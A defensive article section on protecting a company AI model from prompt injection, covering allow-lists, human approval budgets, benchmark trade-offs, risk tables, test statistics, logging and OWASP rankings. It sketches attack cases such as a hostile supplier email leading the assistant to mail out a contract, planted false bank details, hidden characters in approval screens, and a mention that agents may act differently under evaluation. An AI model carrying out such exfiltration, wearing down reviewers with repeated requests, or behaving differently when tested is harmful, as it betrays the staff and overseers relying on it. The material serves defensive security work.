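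An outbound allow-list restricts where data can go, though EchoLeak showed that an approved service may pass it on. For the company assistant, the list should cover mail recipients and calendar guests as well as web addresses. A spending limit belongs in the payment system, where the agent can't change it. It should cap the daily total as well as each payment, or a misled agent could make a hundred payments just under the limit.

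Some actions can be made reversible. The mail tool can move messages to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them, and the calendar can keep the earlier version of a changed entry. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend having ways to roll back an agent's actions, and advise against letting agents write to their own logs. Rollback can't retrieve a contract that has already reached a stranger, so mail to outsiders needs a check before it is sent.

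### When human approval helps

Approval works best for actions that are rare, important and easy for the employee to judge. She knows whether she meant to send the contract to Jo, so a dialog that shows the full address, message and attachment gives her a good chance of catching a mistake or an attack. She is much less likely to notice a problem in a long technical command. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant.

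OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. Even a complete display may not be enough, because an attacker can hide data in characters that don't appear on screen. The application can remove those characters and, as with requests to save a note, show where each value came from.

The number of requests matters too. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and never gets tired. If a misled agent keeps asking, the chance that at least one of *n* independent requests gets through is

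$$1 - 0.9^n$$

If a reviewer has a 10% chance of approving each harmful request, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% after three requests and 93% after 25. Aljumaily and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. With human review as the only barrier and a reviewer who never tired, a fully compromised model still took a severe action in 92.6% of episodes. They suggest an *approval budget*, under which the code refuses further requests after a set number. The simulated reviewer was a formula, and real people may do better or worse. They may become suspicious after the third strange request or start clicking "yes" to everything, which researchers call *confirmation fatigue*.

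An agent can make fewer approval requests if it asks better questions. Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email that lists ten jobs. The agent could ask for approval ten times, or it could ask the employee once to *endorse* the email as trustworthy and then do all ten. One careful decision may well be better than ten careless ones, but if the employee misses a hostile eleventh job in the list, the agent will do that too.

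Requiring an employee to approve the last step also doesn't undo earlier steps. If the assistant has already read confidential files, the employee can stop the email, but the data might still leave through another permitted route.

### How much usefulness the restrictions cost

The most serious objection to strict designs is that people want an assistant that reads an email and deals with it, and these designs prevent that. Measurements partly support this objection, but they vary widely. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, which is a small loss for a large gain in security. But Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for such designs at up to 30% on the same benchmark. ELBA completed roughly twice as many of the messaging tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. The loss depends on the model, the tasks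 and the policies, so a company shouldn't expect to lose only seven points.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It counts a task as failed when a strict system blocks one step, but it lets the undefended system take every step without asking. In practice, many companies would require approval for the undefended system's important actions. The researchers therefore counted how many approvals each design needed. These are their results for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo:

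| Design | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Add labels, and ask only if a check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, the researchers' own design | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia is a version of FIDES in which the planning model knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. The restrictions let the assistant do more without asking for approval, because the code can prove that many actions comply with the policy. On a benchmark of simple browser tasks, Prudentia blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent. Those tasks only involved posting comments and upvoting, so they suited a design that plans before it reads.

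These results are limited because o3-mini is an old model and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every necessary step and stop every attack. A policy check replaces approval only as a defence against attackers. The employee may still want to see an email before it goes out because the assistant might have misunderstood her.

The restrictions in widely used products tend to be narrower than CaMeL's. Kolluri and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, runs read-only tools automatically in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor but asks before using others. In December 2025, Google described Agent Origin Sets, a Chrome feature that limits which websites an agent can read or change. Both restrictions leave most of the user's work unaffected. But hostile text on a permitted website could still influence what the agent does there.

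The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the most cautious advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. That would rule out an assistant that reads contracts and supplier mail. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push staff towards tools with less oversight. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in that argument, but the risk is real, because an employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account bypasses every control described here.

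The company assistant can remain useful under restrictions if they vary by task. It doesn't need the ability to send mail when it is only summarising it. It can carry out "Send the due date to Maria" from a fixed plan. For "do what the supplier asks", it can list the requested actions and let the employee choose which ones to allow. This is less convenient for her, but she would probably want to see that list anyway before the assistant changed a supplier's bank details.

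## How does a team assess a particular system?

A team can only restrict the parts of a system that it has found. For the company assistant, a good way to start is to print the whole context that the application code built for one real request and mark who could have written each passage. This often reveals text missing from the vendor's diagram, such as a tool description or a summary from earlier in the conversation.

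Suppose the company plans a cautious first release. The assistant can send mail and calendar invitations only to company addresses, each message needs the employee's approval, and the chat window doesn't load outside images. The inventory looks like this:

| Part | Who can write to it | Credential | Can data leave through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The developers | None | No |
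| Chat message | The employee, and the author of anything she pastes in | Her login | No |
| Mailbox | Anyone who can email her | Her token, read-only | No |
| Shared drive and its index | All staff, some of whom save outsiders' files there | A service account that can read every file | No |
| Saved conversations and summaries | The application, using text from any other part | The application's database account | No |
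| Memory | The application, using preferences the employee states | The application's database account | No |
| Mail tool | The model writes the request | Her token, send-only | Yes, if an internal address forwards mail outside |
| Calendar tool | The model writes the request | Her token, calendar only | Yes, if outsiders can see the event |
| Chat window | The model writes the answer | Her browser session | Yes, if she clicks an outside link |
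| Model provider | The provider returns the output | The company's access key | Yes, it receives the context of every call |
| Logs | The application | An account that can add entries but not change them | No |

The rule about company addresses doesn't guarantee that mail stays inside the company. An internal mailing list may include a contractor, and a colleague may automatically forward her mail to a private account. The team therefore has to check where mail to each permitted address ends up.

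The service account behind the index is the most powerful credential in the table, although no tool uses it. An attacker who stole it could read the whole drive without involving the model.

An inventory also goes out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that a company keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any that aren't listed. The same comparison works for tools and data sources.

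### The main risks

The team can now ask how each part could fail, both in direct use and under attack:

| Part and case | Failure | Consequence | Existing control | Remaining risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, direct use | The model misreads a due date | Late payment | The answer links to the invoice | Medium: staff may not open it | Head of accounts |
| Inference, attack | The model follows an instruction in a supplier's email | A misleading summary | The code blocks other tools after the model reads outside mail | Medium: the summary can still be false | Application manager |
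| Retrieval, direct use | The search returns a file that somebody shared too widely | An employee reads the directors' pay | Permission checks before and after the search | Medium: the file's own permissions are wrong | Head of IT |
| Retrieval, attack | A planted note gives false bank details | Payment to a thief | The finance system supplies account numbers | Low for payments, medium for other facts | Finance director |
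| Compaction and memory, direct use | A summary drops "don't tell sales yet" | Colleagues learn of a deal early | The employee approves each message | Medium: she may approve out of habit | Head of the employee's department |
| Compaction and memory, attack | Hostile text becomes a saved note | Wrong answers in later sessions | Only stated preferences go into memory | Low: she could paste hostile text | Application manager |
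| Tools, direct use | The assistant invites the wrong colleague | Somebody sees a private meeting title | The approval screen shows the full address | Low: she can cancel the event | Application manager |
| Tools, attack | A misled model asks to email colleagues in the employee's name | A colleague acts on a false request | The code blocks sending, and she approves messages | Low: both controls would have to fail | Head of security |

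The ratings combine impact, likelihood and reversibility, the three factors that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest for classifying an agent's actions. Likelihood is hard to estimate for the attacks, because a trial could show how often the system misreads due dates but not how often someone will attack it. It is more honest to record what an attacker would need, such as an employee's email address or an account on the shared drive, than to make up a percentage.

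Each owner should be able to pay for a better control or switch the feature off. A security team often can't do either for a finance process, so it is a poor owner for the whole table. David C adds that the people who own the risk need to know that prompt injection will remain even after the company buys every available product.

### What one extra permission changes

Six months later, the sales team asks for the assistant to be able to email people outside the company. The developers remove one check on the recipient's address but change nothing in the model, prompts or search.

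The attack on tools changes most, because the assistant already reads private files and outside mail and can now send messages out directly. A hostile email could lead it to send a contract to a stranger. Confusing two people called Jo also becomes serious, because the company can't retrieve a message once it reaches another company's server.

The risks in several other rows also become more serious. If the assistant loses an instruction not to contact a supplier, it could now contact them and end a negotiation. A saved note telling the assistant to copy invoices to an outside address used to be harmless because the code rejected the address, but now the invoices could be sent. The assistant might also send the supplier a wrong due date as the company's written promise, or attach a file whose permissions were set carelessly.

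If the code still blocks sending after the model has read outside mail, the sales team can't use the assistant to answer customers, which is probably why they asked for the change. If the developers relax that rule, the employee's approval is the only existing control left against theft. The team should rate the attack on tools as high until it adds another control, such as restricting recipients to customers already on the employee's account list and refusing attachments. With both in place, medium seems fair rather than low, because the body of a message to a real customer could still contain something private.

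### What a clean test result means

Before release, the team tests the assistant on 100 invoice questions and finds no errors. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

If a system completes 100 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At 1,000 questions a day, that would be 30 wrong answers a day. A single failure in the 100 runs raises the limit to about 4.7%. For larger tests with no failures, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, so it takes about 300 runs without a failure to get below 1% and about 3,000 to get below 0.1%.

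The calculation applies only to the kind of question in the test, so the team should draw its 100 questions at random from those staff really ask, including the badly worded ones. A person has to check the answers against the invoices. The team should also repeat some questions, because output varies between runs.

The 3% limit is easy to misuse when testing attacks. If the team sends ten known attack texts ten times each and all of them fail, the result applies only to those ten texts. An attacker's next email isn't a random draw from the same collection, so the test puts no limit on the success rate of an attack that nobody tried.

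### Testing the whole application

For an adaptive test of the company assistant, the team could create a test employee with an ordinary-looking mailbox and put a fake contract with a unique number on a copy of the shared drive. The tester gets two weeks to send up to perhaps 500 messages from an outside email account. The attack succeeds if the number reaches the tester.

The team should also record each time the model requests a forbidden action and each time the code refuses one. If the model makes 40 such requests and the code blocks them all, the company has lost nothing, but it has learned that its protection depends on the code and that the model offers little resistance. If the team reported only "no successful attacks", readers would miss this. The report should also include the tester's budget and knowledge of the system.

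Another test replaces the model with a short script that requests everything the assistant should never do, such as opening a colleague's mailbox, writing to an outside address or emailing the mailing list that includes a contractor. Ordinary code normally gives the same decision each time, so the 3% problem mostly disappears, and the developers can run hundreds of these cases before every release. The test misses any case the developers forget to include, so the inventory is the best source of cases.

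The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend testing in a sandbox and varying the agent's tools, its autonomy and the presence of other agents. They warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which is a good reason to fill the test mailbox with believable mail. They also say that current methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and miss critical problems, making reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". This seems right for the model's behaviour but too pessimistic for the code around it, which a team can test in the usual way.

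The team should always retest the system after certain changes, including a new model version, an edited system prompt, a changed tool or a new data source. The provider may also update a hosted model, so the team should choose a fixed version if one is available. An attack that failed against the old model may succeed against the new one, so the adaptive tester needs time with each major version.

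Small tests often miss small declines in accuracy. If a change doubles the rate of wrong due dates from 2% to 4%, a test of 100 questions would show on average two errors before the change and four after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team would need roughly 1,100 questions in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most companies won't check that many answers by hand, but a program can check due dates against the finance system.

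### Logs that explain a decision

Testing won't find everything, so the company also needs records good enough to reconstruct what went wrong. David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. A useful set for the company assistant would be:

| Record | What an investigator can learn | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
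| Employee, time and a task number | Whose request started the task | Shows when each person worked and on what |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools, with settings | Whether a recent change caused the failure | Almost none |
| Identifier and fingerprint of each email, file and note in the context | Which outside text could have influenced the model | Shows what each person read |
| Full context and output | The exact wording | Copies private mail, contracts and pay details |
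| Tool request, credential, the code's decision and the service's reply | What really happened, whatever the assistant told the employee | Shows recipients and message contents |
| The approval screen and the employee's response | What she agreed to | Keeps a record of her mistakes |
| Changes to memory and permissions | How a fault could return later | May include health or family details |

Suppose a contractor mentions a price list that he should not have seen. An investigator checks the mail server and finds that the assistant sent the list to an internal mailing list on Tuesday. The investigator uses the task number to find the tool request and then the context, which included an email from an unknown sender. The investigator then searches for that email's fingerprint and finds that three other employees' sessions also loaded it.

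The log still doesn't prove that the email caused the message. The investigator can test this by replaying the saved context in a sandbox, say 50 times as it was and 50 times with the email removed. If the model outputs a request to send the price list in 30 of the first 50 runs and none of the others, the email almost certainly contributed. This test only works if the company kept the full context and can still run the same model version.

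The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that long reasoning chains and repeated context make agents' logs large and hard to read. Size is a minor problem for this assistant. A six-call request can send 75,000 tokens to the model, but only about 15,000 are distinct because the application resends the history with each call. If the log saves each passage once, at about four characters per token, 1,000 such requests a day take up about 60 megabytes.

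Loss of privacy is the more serious drawback. The log gathers passages from everybody's mail in one place and may keep a message after its owner has deleted it. It is also a better target for thieves than any single mailbox. In many countries, data protection law limits how long a company may keep such records and what it may do with them. Employees may also avoid asking about sick leave if they think a manager will read the question.

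A short retention period leaves less data in the logs but can defeat an investigation. Aim Security reported the EchoLeak vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025, and the public learned about it in June. A customer who kept full logs for only 30 days couldn't have checked the first months of that period. One compromise is to keep identifiers, fingerprints and tool calls for a year, and to keep the full text for a month, encrypted and requiring two people to open it. After the full text is deleted, the company could still find out which sessions had loaded a known hostile email, but it couldn't replay them.

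Somebody also has to look at the logs before an incident. Repeated refusals from the application code should trigger an alert. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend comparing agents' own reports with system logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

### What the published frameworks add

A team's own table will have gaps, and an outside list can help find them. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. SC Media, in an article produced with the OWASP project, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) give the same order:

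1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, such as a leaked system prompt
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Other accounts give a different order. TechFeed swaps the fourth and fifth entries, and ReversingLabs lists misinformation before unbounded consumption in sixth and seventh place. OWASP's announcement (2026) doesn't give the full order, so a team citing a rank should take it from the Top 10 document itself.

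For the company assistant, the missing subjects matter more than the order. The risk table above has no row for a runaway bill, a compromised model file, or a script that arrives in an answer and runs in the employee's browser, and the team should add all three.

The ranking is also a weak guide to how often incidents happen, because a vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of it and recorded incidents for a quarter. The project didn't want one noisy year of data to override expert judgement. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and that software could classify 6,639 of them.

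Prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten if incidents alone had decided the ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the low count can't confirm it, because unnoticed attacks or a lack of interest among attackers would produce the same number. A hostile email that misled one company's assistant would probably never enter a vulnerability database.

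Invicti says the low incident count shows that the defences are working. But Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Both could be true if the controls around the models are stopping most attacks, but the incident data doesn't show that either. Prompt injection deserves its place on the list because a successful attack can do serious harm and no complete fix exists.

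Misinformation had the opposite result. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top based on incidents. Invicti describes this as the widest gap in the list. The gap is a reason for a company not to spend its whole budget on defending against attackers, since an assistant can also misread legitimate invoices.

The other frameworks do different jobs:

| Framework | What it contributes | How the team could use it |
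|---|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM list | Common risks when a model is one component of an application | Check the risk table for missing subjects |
| OWASP's agentic list | Risks when a model acts through tools and memory | Check tools, permissions and saved notes |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems | Turn each attack row into a test |
| NIST's AI security work | A framework for managing AI risk, guidance on checking every access request, and recent practices for incidents involving agents | Assign responsibilities, design access checks and prepare for incidents |
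| ETSI's baseline standard | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Set requirements for developers and suppliers |

The company assistant answers questions and takes actions, so the team needs both OWASP lists. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on the agentic list, which it published last December.

ATLAS, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, follows the pattern of MITRE's widely used ATT&CK catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend ATLAS for modelling threats but caution that it focuses on weaknesses in language models and may miss some attacks unique to agents.

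A specification from ETSI, a European standards body, comes closest to something a buyer can write into a contract. David C aligned his advice on prompt injection with it, and that advice covers staff awareness, secure design, making attacks harder, and monitoring. OWASP's 2026 document maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and two from NIST. Invicti's list of the nine doesn't include the ETSI specification, so a company that has to meet it will need to do that mapping itself.

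None of these documents show whether a particular mailing list includes a contractor. A supplier's claim to "cover the OWASP Top 10" is also hard to interpret without the tests behind it.

Lists like these treat risks one at a time, but some failures arise from several parts together, even when each works as intended. For these, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis. The team picks an action the system can take, such as sending a message, and asks when it would be harmful to take it, omit it, or take it too early or too late. Asking about "too early" quickly leads the team to the message about the deal that sales shouldn't know about yet, even though the mail tool, the summary and the permissions have no obvious fault.

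### Whether to deploy it

Even the cautious first release goes against the advice of the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They argue that because standards and evaluation methods are immature, a company should assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly and put containment ahead of efficiency. They also ask whether the company needs an agent at all. If most questions are about due dates, a report from the finance system would answer them without a model.

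Supporters of wider use argue that strong controls lower the risk of a task. Dave Hayes of the security company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a misled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry." On this view, reading a supplier's confidential email can be low-risk as long as the assistant can't send it anywhere.

In the same article, Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues more radically that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it fresh each time. He thinks more gates and approvals are the wrong response, and would instead have agents detect failures quickly and adapt. This could work well for a calendar event in the wrong time zone, which the assistant can notice and correct, but it is a poor plan for a contract that has already reached a competitor.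 A company can also forbid one result, such as mail to an unknown address, without predicting everything an agent might do.

The guidance itself leaves some room for wider use. It includes controls for high-stakes actions, such as short-lived credentials and human approval, which would have little purpose if agents did only trivial work. But neither side offers figures on how often well-controlled agents cause serious losses, so the company has to decide without them.

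A staged release is reasonable for this assistant. The assistant starts in one department, where it searches only approved reference documents. If that goes well, it gains read access to the mailbox, then the ability to send approved messages to colleagues. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend this sort of gradual expansion, although the mailbox stage goes beyond their limit on sensitive data. The owners should accept that exception in writing and shouldn't make it for mail that must never leak, such as the legal department's.

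The company should set the conditions for each stage before the pilot begins, when nobody yet depends on the assistant. For example, it might require that 300 sampled answers contain no permission errors, that the code passes every scripted test, and that no planted data leaves the company during an adaptive test. It also needs a condition for going back. If private data reaches the wrong person, the team withdraws the tool responsible that day and keeps it off until they have found the cause.

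Mail to outsiders should come last, with the employee approving every message. The company should not let the assistant send outside mail unattended while it can read both strangers' messages and private files. A 3% limit on errors, or even 0.1%, is not low enough when the attacker can choose the wording and a single message can disclose a contract.
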